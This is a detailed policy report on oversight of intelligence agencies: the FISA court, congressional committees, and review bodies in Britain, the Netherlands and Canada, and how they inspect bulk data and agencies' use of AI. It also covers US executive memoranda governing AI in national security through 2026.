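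Agencies still collect messages that Americans send to a target. A second set of rules, called minimization procedures, therefore limits how long agencies can keep information about Americans and who they can share it with. The court checks whether both sets of rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It has 30 days to finish unless it extends the deadline, and existing collection can continue in the meantime.

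In 2011 the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under this law. About 91% came from internet companies, through a programme called PRISM. The NSA intercepted the other 9% as they crossed the internet, a method it called upstream collection. The court understood that the upstream equipment picked out individual messages that were sent to or from a target's address or mentioned it. It also understood that technical filters would keep out messages between people in the United States, except in "theoretically possible" cases.

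On 2 May 2011 the government told the court, in a letter headed "Clarification", that the upstream equipment copied whole "transactions", units of internet traffic that sometimes contain several messages, as when a webmail service loads a user's inbox. If one message in a transaction mentioned a target, the NSA received all of them. It had collected messages this way since before the court first approved the programme in 2008.

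Judge John Bates asked how many domestic messages the NSA was collecting, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) describes how the agency made its estimate. NSA staff examined a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million that the agency had collected upstream in six months. The sample contained 5,081 bundles of messages, ten of which included at least one wholly domestic message. The NSA estimated from this that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing wholly domestic messages a year. It could not tell whether another 224 bundles in the sample contained domestic messages.

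Bates also wanted to know how many domestic messages were among the single-message transactions, which the NSA had set aside without further analysis. The NSA gave no estimate, but said that domestic messages should be no more common among these than among the bundles. Bates therefore applied the rate of ten in 5,081, about 0.2%, to roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions. This gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. His figure is an upper estimate based on ten examples. The national security blog emptywheel calls the NSA's response a refusal, and says that members of the Senate intelligence committee were seeking similar information at the time.

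On 3 October 2011 Bates approved most of the programme but ruled that the NSA's handling of the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA would delete a bundle if an analyst opened it and recognised a domestic message. It would keep the rest for at least five years without marking them as bundles, so each analyst had to look for Americans' messages afresh, even if a colleague had already reviewed the bundle. The government had 30 days to fix the violations or stop collecting most of the bundles. Among other changes, it cut the storage period for upstream data to two years, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found the new rules a more reasonable balance.

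In a footnote, Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The first concerned the phone records, and the second concerned a programme that had collected internet metadata in bulk since 2004. Almost every record in the metadata programme contained some data that the court had not authorised, which the NSA discovered only after a full review in August 2009.

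Bates had to depend on the NSA in the same way. He noted that nobody could meaningfully review millions of transactions, so he and the agency had to draw conclusions from samples that the NSA selected and read. He also warned that internet companies kept changing their services, and that nobody could specify what the equipment would collect in future. In the same opinion, he allowed the NSA and the CIA to search most Section 702 data for particular Americans, as the FBI could already do with other data it had collected under the act. The FBI's violations of the rules for such searches later caused a separate dispute.

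### What Congress knew before Snowden

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret FISA court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied many classified documents. Over the following days the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* also revealed PRISM.

The intelligence committees already knew about both programmes. A stamp dated 5 March 2009 on the pages of the phone-records file cites the legal provisions on reporting to Congress, which suggests that the government gave the file to the committees within days of Walton's order. Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had tried to warn the public without revealing secrets. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot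 Act, the 2001 law behind the phone-records orders.

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier. Senators on the committee knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it in public without disclosing a classified programme. After Edward Snowden's leak, Clapper apologised and called his answer "clearly erroneous".

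Wyden and Udall could have asked the committee to start the Senate's procedure for disclosing secrets, but that requires a majority vote, and the committee's leaders supported the programmes. The Constitution would probably have protected them from prosecution if they had revealed the programmes in a speech in the chamber, but the Senate could have punished them.

Most other members of Congress knew much less when they voted to renew the Patriot Act provision. In 2009 and 2011 the executive branch wrote classified papers on the bulk programmes and asked the intelligence committees to let all members read them in a secure room. The Senate committee made the 2011 paper available to all senators. The House committee did not extend the invitation to House members that year, so those first elected in 2010 could vote without having had a chance to read either paper.

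President Obama responded to the leaks by saying that all three branches of government had approved and overseen the programmes. The US government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013) made the legal case for the phone-records programme that August. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the FISA court had accepted that these could include records of nearly everyone's calls.

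The president's reply had some merit. The court had renewed the programme repeatedly after 2009, when it knew about the violations, and Congress had extended the law. But before 2009 the court had approved the programme on the basis of a false account of how the NSA used the records. Many of the legislators who voted to extend the law did not know that the government was using it to collect records in bulk. The court and Congress also relied on the executive for much of their information about its programmes.

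The leak gave the ordinary courts a chance to examine that approval. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. The order Snowden leaked named a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of that company, so it could use the order to show that the NSA was collecting its records.

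Judge William Pauley rejected the ACLU's challenge to the phone-records programme in December 2013, partly because he thought the FISA court and Congress were overseeing it adequately. emptywheel's *Judge Pauley’s Deliberate Blind Spot* objects that he cited Bates's review of upstream collection as evidence, rather than Walton's findings about the phone records. In May 2015 an appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Congress voted to end the phone-records programme the following month.

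### The interrogation study and the committee's computers

The CIA's interrogation programme began in 2002. Until September 2006, only the chair and vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee received briefings on it, Dianne Feinstein told the Senate when she chaired the committee (*CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, 2014). The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the other members only hours before President George W. Bush announced the programme publicly.

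In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. The White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence had objected to destroying them. CIA director Michael Hayden assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency's written cables were "a more than adequate representation" of what the tapes had shown, and offered to let staff read them. Two staff members spent many months reading the cables on nights and weekends. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations and prison conditions were far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. The committee then voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

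The committee wanted the CIA to deliver the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor as director, instead offered access at a secure building in Virginia, on a computer network owned and run by the CIA. The committee accepted on condition that its staff would have a separate drive, which no one at the CIA except computer technicians could access. The CIA eventually supplied more than 6.2 million pages, without an index, after contractors had read each page several times.

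In 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents had disappeared from the network. Feinstein said that the CIA first denied removing them, then blamed its technicians, and then said that the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. By her count, the CIA removed roughly 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 in May. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) gives a total of 926 documents and dates the removal to May. The board said the CIA removed the documents because it had mistakenly released them before checking whether the president could withhold them. The White House then reviewed them, and the CIA returned most of them.

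That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA analysis, now known as the Panetta review, on the network. According to Feinstein, it acknowledged significant wrongdoing and agreed with the committee on points that the CIA officially disputed in its June 2013 response to the study. The staff then took a printed portion to a safe in the Senate. The CIA maintained that it had never meant to share the review.

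CIA lawyers suspected that the staff had the review, so in January 2014 they had technicians search the committee's drive for it. The director, John Brennan, told Feinstein about the search on 15 January. When she made the dispute public in March, he denied that the CIA had hacked the committee's computers, saying that "nothing could be further from the truth", as the ABA Journal's *Feinstein* reports.

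In July, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) reached a different conclusion. It found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the technicians were not candid when investigators first interviewed them. After Brennan ordered a halt on 14 January, the CIA's security office still searched the committee staff's emails for keywords and read some of them.

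The CIA had also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, but the inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation. The acting general counsel, who made it, had relied on inaccurate information from colleagues. He had previously been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme. According to an account of the inspector general's findings quoted in emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), the search tool that the CIA had given the committee did not enforce limits on access until April 2013. A Senate staff member had alerted the CIA to the fault in November 2012.

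The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan apologised and convened the accountability board, which recommended that the CIA discipline nobody. The board emphasised that the two sides had never signed a final agreement, that the committee's staff saw a warning at each login that the CIA might monitor them, and that CIA employees had searched the committee's side before, sometimes at the staff's request. It accepted that the security office had inappropriately read five of the committee's emails but thought none was important. These points make the lawyers' mistake easier to understand. The committee was also in a weak position, because it was investigating the CIA on a network where the CIA could watch its work.

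The committee had approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012. It published a declassified summary two years later, concluding that the CIA had misled Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about the interrogations and had impeded oversight. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled anyone.

### Four kinds of failure and what the checks caught

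Nobody inside the NSA understood the whole phone records system. Stiffer penalties for lying to the court would probably have made little difference, because the officials who signed the reports seem to have believed them. To find out what the NSA was doing, Alexander's engineers and lawyers had to trace the data through every component. This took about five months and revealed problems that had not appeared in nearly three years of regular reports to the court.

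Overseers can also be misinformed when someone at the agency knows the truth. CIA officers knew how they were treating prisoners, and the people who built the upstream equipment presumably knew that it copied whole transactions, but the overseers did not get an accurate account of either. Questioning the staff who did the work would have helped, as would reading their original records, which the two Senate staff members did with the cables.

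Wyden had the facts but could not use them. More briefings would not have helped him, because he needed either a majority on the committee or a way for the public to learn the general outline of the programme. Before 2006, the two senators who knew about the interrogations were even more restricted, because they could not discuss them with most of their committee.

The agency's control of the evidence did the most damage in the interrogation case. The CIA destroyed the tapes, chose which documents to release, removed some of them and searched the investigators' files. Bates faced a less hostile version of the same problem because he had to rely on the NSA to count its own errors.

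The checks still caught a good deal. Justice Department lawyers recognised the alert list as a violation after a single briefing. Bates forced changes to upstream collection, and the CIA's inspector general contradicted the agency's accusation against Senate staff. The NSA also reported many of its own violations. In October 2008, before anyone had questioned the alert list, it disclosed that 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the phone records over five days in April, using 2,373 foreign numbers that the agency had not checked against the court's standard. The NSA changed its software to make analysts confirm that they wanted to use the restricted records. One analyst failed to install the update and broke the rule again, and two others broke it even with the new software.

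The documents give different figures for the scale of that last violation. Walton's order refers to 280 phone numbers, while the Justice Department's memorandum refers to 280 searches. The NSA's later review, which covers a period nearly twice as long, lists three analysts and only 14 different numbers. The analysts may have searched for the same numbers repeatedly, but an overseer who saw only one of these documents could have badly misjudged the problem.

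Before January 2009 the NSA's auditors spot-checked analysts' searches or reviewed a single day's worth, according to a statement by Alexander quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013). One of these checks found improper searches, but the alert list, which compared thousands of unapproved numbers with the phone records every day, ran for 32 months before anyone reported it to the court.

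## 2013 to 2026: review bodies outside the United States that inspect agency systems

The FISA court learned about the alert list only when the Justice Department reported it. Review bodies in several other democracies send their own staff into the agencies, and in some countries these inspectors can search agency systems directly. Snowden's documents also described bulk surveillance by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By 2019, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada had passed new laws on who approves and inspects intelligence work.

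All three countries separate approval from inspection. Someone outside the agency must approve its use of certain intrusive powers in advance, and inspectors later check how it used them. The approver reads the agency's description of a planned operation, which inspectors can compare with the files, logs and software. Inspectors can also examine current operations, which Britain's parliamentary committee generally cannot do.

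### Britain: two signatures and an advisory panel

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must issue the warrant for bulk interception and for most of the intelligence agencies' other intrusive operations. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it. Officials call this the double lock. The judge reviews the minister's conclusion that the operation is necessary and proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies the intrusion. In an urgent case the agency can start before a judge approves the warrant, but a judge must review it within three working days.

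The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and runs an office, IPCO, that inspects how some 600 public authorities use covert powers. Most of these authorities are police forces, councils and regulators. In 2024 the office authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

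The double lock depends on what the agency tells the judge. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed that it had lost proper control of data in one of its computer environments and could not be sure that it was deleting material on time. Judges had been approving warrants on MI5's assurance that it handled the data lawfully, although people inside MI5 had known about the risk for years. The fault was in the system that stored the results, so no single warrant application would have revealed it.

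The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully, but did not order MI5 to delete it. People can complain to the tribunal without proving that an agency targeted them, and it can rule on the law by assuming that the facts they allege are true. This avoids the obstacle that defeated the American challenge to Section 702. Someone who suspected that a model had wrongly flagged them could therefore complain. But the tribunal usually tells unsuccessful complainants only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the agency watched them lawfully or did not watch them.

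The 2016 act also gave the commissioner a Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly describes it as a group of six academics, former spies and technical specialists. Its chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist whose research includes AI, and IPCO (2026) announced her reappointment for two more years. The panel advises the commissioner, who decides what to publish. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, much of the advice is too sensitive to release, and none of it is the office's own policy.

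In April 2025 the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) published a document setting out which uses of AI concern it, and a framework from its Technology Advisory Panel for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. The office is concerned only with AI that public authorities use in connection with investigatory powers, particularly where it affects privacy or widens surveillance (IPCO, 2025). That clearly includes a model that sorts intercepted messages, but probably not one that drafts an assessment from newspapers, even if a minister relies on the assessment. Inspectors now use a framework to identify which cases fall within their remit.

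The office's error statistics are similarly limited because the act defines an error as a failure to comply with its rules. A model's mistake in ranking an important message too low would count only if the agency also broke a rule. Intelligence agencies reported more errors in 2024 than in 2023, but IPCO judged none of them serious.

Britain's intelligence agencies complained that the act's safeguards for bulk personal datasets were excessive for widely available material and made it harder to train machine-learning models, according to David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed the act for the government in 2023. He recommended lighter rules, and Parliament adopted them in 2024 for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge now approves a category of such datasets, and the agency can then add individual datasets to it. Civil liberties groups objected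 that people do not give up all privacy by posting something in public, and that software can infer much more from millions of posts than a reader could from one.

In 2023 the UK foreign secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain assessments, the first time any public authority had withheld documents from him. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the assessments in September 2024.

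### What the Strasbourg court requires

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception in two cases, *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Its judgments bind Britain and the Netherlands but not Canada. The court accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk, and divided the process into four stages: collecting the messages, applying search terms to them, having analysts examine the results, and keeping, using or sharing what the analysts produce. It held that the intrusion on privacy grows as the process advances.

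The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". A state must assess at every stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation when the agency defines its purpose and scope. The state must also provide for supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards.

Britain's previous law, which the 2016 act had already replaced, failed this test. Under that law, ministers alone approved warrants, applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to an identifiable person did not need prior internal approval. In Sweden, a court approved operations in advance, but the country still lost its case, partly because its review of operations afterwards was inadequate.

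Much of the judgments' reasoning applies to modern AI, although they do not discuss it. The court covered automated searches, including complex queries, and required clear rules on how agencies select, examine and use intercepted material. It also extended the main safeguards to metadata. An agency could not plausibly argue that software which ranks or summarises intercepted messages is exempt from supervision because it runs after collection.

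The requirement for independent approval is harder to apply. The court required approval at the start of an operation, so an agency that runs a new model on the same messages two years later would not obviously need fresh authorisation. The extra protection for search terms about identifiable people applies only where an agency uses search terms, and a model that scores everyone in a dataset for suspicious behaviour may not use any.

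The 2021 judgments concern interception, so for data that an agency bought, hacked or received from a partner, lawyers would have to rely on the court's wider case law on privacy. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that the police had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify him from images posted online, and it called for detailed rules and strong safeguards. Although the case involved police, the court treated the analysis of existing images as an intrusion that needed its own justification. The Strasbourg cases probably require supervision of AI analysis, but not independent approval of each new model.

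### The Netherlands: approval in advance or inspection afterwards

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Since 2018, a three-member committee, the TIB, has had to confirm that a minister's permission for hacking, tapping or bulk interception is lawful before either service can act on it. A negative ruling cancels the permission. At least two members must have long experience as judges, and the third seat has gone to a technical expert. The committee can ask the services for more information or a presentation. The TIB says it assessed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. A separate body, the CTIVD, checks during and after an operation whether the services obey the rules.

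The services complained that this was too slow for operations against foreign state hackers, who can switch servers within days. A request also had to describe the technical risks of breaking into a system, sometimes before the service knew much about the system. The government proposed to move some of these checks from the TIB to the CTIVD. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in protest in 2022 because he thought the change would remove much of the technical scrutiny before an operation began.

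A temporary law took effect on 1 July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. Under this law, the head of a service can approve the initial exploration of a computer system without going to the TIB. The TIB also no longer reviews the description of technical risks. In return, the CTIVD gained binding powers over these parts of an operation and can stop unlawful conduct. In its other work, it can usually only recommend changes.

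Setting up the new inspection powers took longer than enacting the services' new freedoms. CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), says the government promised it ten extra posts in 2022, but it could not fill most of them until it obtained more office space in April 2025. Not all of its binding supervision was running until October 2025. Ministers had told parliament in June that the services were not yet using the law in full, so the delay may have mattered less than the dates suggest. The Dutch government's early evaluation of the law, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), relies on the services' assessment of their own work, with separate findings from the two oversight bodies. The CTIVD noted that it still had little experience of using its binding powers.

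The AIVD had already been slow to complete the existing procedure for urgent cases, in which a minister can give oral permission but must then submit the request to the TIB without delay. In July 2024 the two bodies complained that the AIVD had not submitted requests without delay in most cases over the previous six months. They warned that the longer the AIVD waited, the harder it became to destroy everything it had gathered if the TIB then rejected the request. The interior minister replied 14 months later that urgent situations varied too much for a precise definition of "without delay".

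The Dutch government has also raised a problem with renewals. Reviewers consider what a power has produced so far when they decide whether continued use is proportionate. Some investigations may produce little for a long time, so the services could have to stop using the power before they find anything.

AI gives reasons for both continuous inspection and prior approval. A service may update a model many times after someone approves it, which favours continuous inspection by people who can halt its use. But prior approval matters more if the service plans to train a model on the data, because deleting the dataset later does not remove what the model has learned from it.

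The government plans to merge the two bodies into one that would approve operations, inspect them and handle complaints. Both bodies support the merger, provided the new body has binding powers. After the merger, the same people could follow an operation from the request to the final use of the data.

### What Dutch inspectors found inside the systems

The CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems at both services. Employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can hire outside experts. It judges whether the services act lawfully, and leaves their effectiveness to ministers, parliament and the national audit office.

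The CTIVD's early work on automated analysis was patchy. In 2020 the pandemic prevented it from finishing planned sample checks. The same year, it ruled in a report that an analysis of a large set of airline passenger data had been unlawful, mainly because of poor record-keeping.

In another 2020 investigation, the CTIVD found that the services had unlawfully declared entire bulk datasets relevant so that they could keep them, and it recommended destroying the datasets immediately. In the Dutch government's reply, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2020), ministers accepted the recommendations except those on destroying data. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained to the CTIVD's complaints division, whose decisions are binding, and in 2022 the Dutch government announced that the datasets would be destroyed.

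The most detailed recent findings are in CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026). Bulk datasets are large collections of personal data, mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will investigate. The inspectors themselves searched the services' systems, read internal policies and permissions, and followed a risk-based sample of datasets from preparation to deletion. They did not examine how the services obtained the data, what the services shared with foreign partners, or the products of bulk interception, which have separate rules.

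They found that the services held bulk data in many places without central control and had not recognised some collections as bulk data. Several employees could open restricted datasets after their permission had ended, or without ever having been given it. The services had discovered and reported most of these incidents themselves.

The logs recorded who had searched which data, but often not whether that person had permission at the time. Access rules changed and staff moved between departments, and the services did not keep enough of that history for an inspector to establish reliably whether a search was permitted. The logs also failed to distinguish a search from later use of the results, so an inspector could not reliably tell what somebody had done with a record after retrieving it.

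The finding most closely related to AI concerns data the services used "in support" of their work, for example to improve models or software. Some departments exempted this data from the normal rules on access, retention and data reduction. The inspectors accepted that restricting access to a few employees was a reasonable safeguard in practice, but ruled the exemption unlawful because no statute provided for it.

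The reviewers found no sign of improper algorithms in the sampled datasets. This is only partly reassuring, because staff in those cases were looking up specific details such as phone numbers. The services also analyse bulk data for patterns that might reveal unknown threats, and the sample provides little evidence about that work. The CTIVD warned that AI could make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive.

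Dutch ministers accepted most of the CTIVD's recommendations in *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). They promised better logs, but said the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible. They also said they would study automated ways of tracing a piece of data from its source to the intelligence it supports, weighing the benefit against storage and security needs. They conceded that the support exemption had no legal basis and promised to address it in a new intelligence act. Until then, the services would discuss their current practice with the CTIVD.

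The ministers rejected only the recommendation for a framework to decide when the services should assess several datasets together. They argued that the safeguards for a dataset should depend on its own contents, and that a combined assessment could put nearly harmless data under strict controls. They also argued that administrative pressure was already making human error more likely. Yet in the same letter they defended bulk data partly by saying that the services can combine it, for instance to establish whether someone is linked to a foreign state. Software makes combining datasets easier, so assessing each one separately will probably underestimate the intrusion more as the tools improve.

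In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis at both Dutch intelligence services. It plans to survey the applications, estimate their risks to citizens' rights, and then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of particular uses. In the meantime it has also inspected how the services filter bulk-intercepted data, the subject of the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026).

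### Canada: one review across the whole government

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides whether ministers had reasonable grounds for certain authorisations, and an agency cannot act on one until the commissioner agrees. These include authorisations for foreign intelligence collection by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals agency, and for the classes of data about Canadians that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) may collect in bulk.

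The rules on datasets followed a dispute over data analysis by CSIS. From 2006 the agency kept information about the communications of people who posed no threat, and mined it at a special centre. The Federal Court had approved the warrants used to collect the information, but it learned about the centre only from a report by the review committee that then inspected CSIS. The committee had no power to stop the programme. In 2016 the court ruled that CSIS had kept the data illegally and had failed in its duty to be candid with the court.

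The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced that committee in July 2019. Earlier reviewers were each attached to a particular agency, but NSIRA can examine any national security or intelligence activity in the federal government and judge whether it is lawful, reasonable and necessary. By law it can see everything an agency holds except cabinet confidences. But in its early years it reported that it could not search CSE's systems freely, and that CSE had offered to have its own employees run searches for the reviewers, which would make the review depend partly on the agency being reviewed.

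In October 2025 NSIRA wrote to the prime minister and 12 other ministers to open a review of AI in national security. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) covers how departments define, use and govern AI. The reviewers may ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, and may independently inspect some technical systems. They intend to identify gaps and produce a baseline for later reviews, so the first results may describe how agencies use AI without testing any one model in depth. In December 2025 NSIRA still listed the review as in progress.

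The Canadian review is well timed because some of the tools are new. Canadian agencies already use AI for tasks ranging from translation to detecting malicious software, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026). CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reports that CSIS planned an early 2026 pilot of tools to transcribe recordings, translate material and examine documents. Before staff come to depend on these tools, reviewers could ask CSIS to keep the records that reviewers will need later.

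### Few inspectors and a growing workload

The CTIVD had 30 people in early 2026, including its board members, and an annual budget of about €4 million. Its staff have legal, technical and operational backgrounds, but its annual report does not give a number for each. They oversee two intelligence services, handle complaints against them and carry out the new binding supervision. In late 2025 they also began a continuous investigation of bulk interception.

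IPCO is larger but has far more to inspect. For 2025/26 the government gave it £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020. The office had already reduced the number of judges and their working days, and moved more inspections online. The IPCO report describes the growing use of AI as a new challenge and warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions on communications data. Underfunding oversight could therefore cause the delays that agencies complain about.

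Each review body can inspect only its own country's intelligence services, even though these services exchange large amounts of data with foreign partners and sometimes process it jointly. The CTIVD meets seven other European review bodies twice a year, but national secrecy laws prevent them from discussing particular operations. If a Dutch service used a model that a foreign partner had trained, Dutch inspectors could examine how the service used it but would have no right to see the partner's training data or test results.

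## 2019 to 2026: directives and laws written for AI in intelligence work

Dutch inspectors used a statute to rule the "support" exemption unlawful. Their American counterparts mostly judge an agency's AI against rules that the executive branch wrote for itself and can quickly replace, as President Trump did on 5 June 2026 when he rescinded the most detailed rules so far. Congress has put some duties into law since 2022 but has left the DNI and the agencies to fill in most of the detail.

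### Ethical principles in 2020 and legal duties from 2022

In July 2020, during Trump's first term, the DNI's office published six ethical principles for AI in intelligence work. Under these principles, agencies should obey the law, be transparent and accountable, counter bias, keep human judgment in decisions, secure their systems and draw on good science. A longer ethics framework based on the principles lists questions for staff who buy, build or use AI, including what the system is for, which legal limits apply to its data, how it was tested, when a person has to make the decision, and who is responsible for each version.

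Both documents are public, but they are guidance, so an agency can skip a question without a waiver and does not have to show its answers to anyone outside the agency. The principles presumably remain in effect in December 2026, since Trump's new memorandum does not mention them and they are four years older than the policy it rescinded.

Congress turned some of this into law in December 2022, in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. Section 6702 requires the DNI to set policies and standards for how agencies acquire, develop and use AI, and requires the head of each agency to name a senior official to lead on AI. The act also called for audits by inspectors general. Section 6702 is still in force, but it prohibits no particular use of AI, so its effect depends on the DNI's policies. A 2026 Senate bill refers to inventories of AI uses that agencies apparently keep under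 guidance based on this section. Agencies don't have to publish these inventories.

### The October 2024 memorandum and its framework

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which his executive order had required a year earlier. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it by far the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI at the time. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, much of it about computing power, talent and the security of American AI companies. The rules for individual systems were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework covered AI in national security systems, which OMB's rules for civilian agencies leave out.

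The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason;
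- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

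Some of these rules added little to existing law. The ban on using AI to unlawfully suppress speech, for example, covered conduct that was already illegal. The rule on intelligence analysis was more useful, because no older law required agencies to warn readers that a machine had written a report. It applied when NGA began to label its machine-generated products in 2025, and when the CIA disclosed in April 2026 that AI had generated an intelligence report.

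A second, larger category, high-impact AI, covered uses in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. The framework listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act against them, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat to inform decisions about their liberty, job or right to enter the country. The list also included finished intelligence analysis that AI alone produced and circulated, so warning readers did not exempt an agency from the further safeguards.

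Agencies had 180 days to begin applying minimum practices to high-impact uses. An agency had to weigh each system's expected benefits against its risks, check the quality of its data and test it in realistic conditions. People who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to evaluate it, but they could work for the same agency. The agency also had to train operators, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), give staff a way to report misuse, and keep monitoring the system in use.

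The framework gave federal employees protections close to the notice and appeal that OMB expects of civilian agencies. When AI contributed to a decision against an employee, such as a dismissal, the agency generally had to tell the employee and offer a way to contest the decision. People whom an agency watched or investigated had no such right, because notice would reveal the investigation.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system. To do so, the officer had to conclude in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer also had to keep a central record of waivers and review them when circumstances changed. This power did not extend to the prohibitions.

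Each agency had to give the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact AI uses every year, including those under a waiver. Although the framework was public, the lists were not, and it did not require agencies to send them to Congress. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees could request a list under their general powers if they knew to ask.

### What Trump revoked and what he put in its place

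Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day back in office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day but left the national security memorandum and its framework in place for another 16 months.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial models where they can, and ensure systems are reliable and controllable. It prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

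Like the 2024 ban on unlawfully suppressing speech, the ban on unlawful surveillance is weak because it prohibits what the law already prohibits. The published text contains none of the old framework's specific limits on inferring emotions, sorting people by biometric data or issuing unlabelled machine analysis. It also does not define high-impact AI or list minimum practices. Under a clause that is standard in presidential orders, no one can sue to enforce it.

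Trump gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems, 90 days to issue a detailed policy on governing AI. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether they met it. A classified annex was due the same day. Unless agencies kept similar rules of their own, they had no minimum practices to follow between the rescission and the new policy.

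The new policy must include reporting requirements and should match OMB's civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate". If it follows those rules closely, it will bring back high-impact uses, minimum practices and waivers by chief AI officers. But the agencies that have to obey the policy also have a large part in writing it. OMB and the committee must consult intelligence agencies, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which sets out how the committee works, also defines the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for national security systems.

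The June memorandum generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can make an exception for no more than a year, and must personally report it to two White House officials within 30 days. The published text sets no such time limit or reporting requirement for an agency that wants to skip a test.

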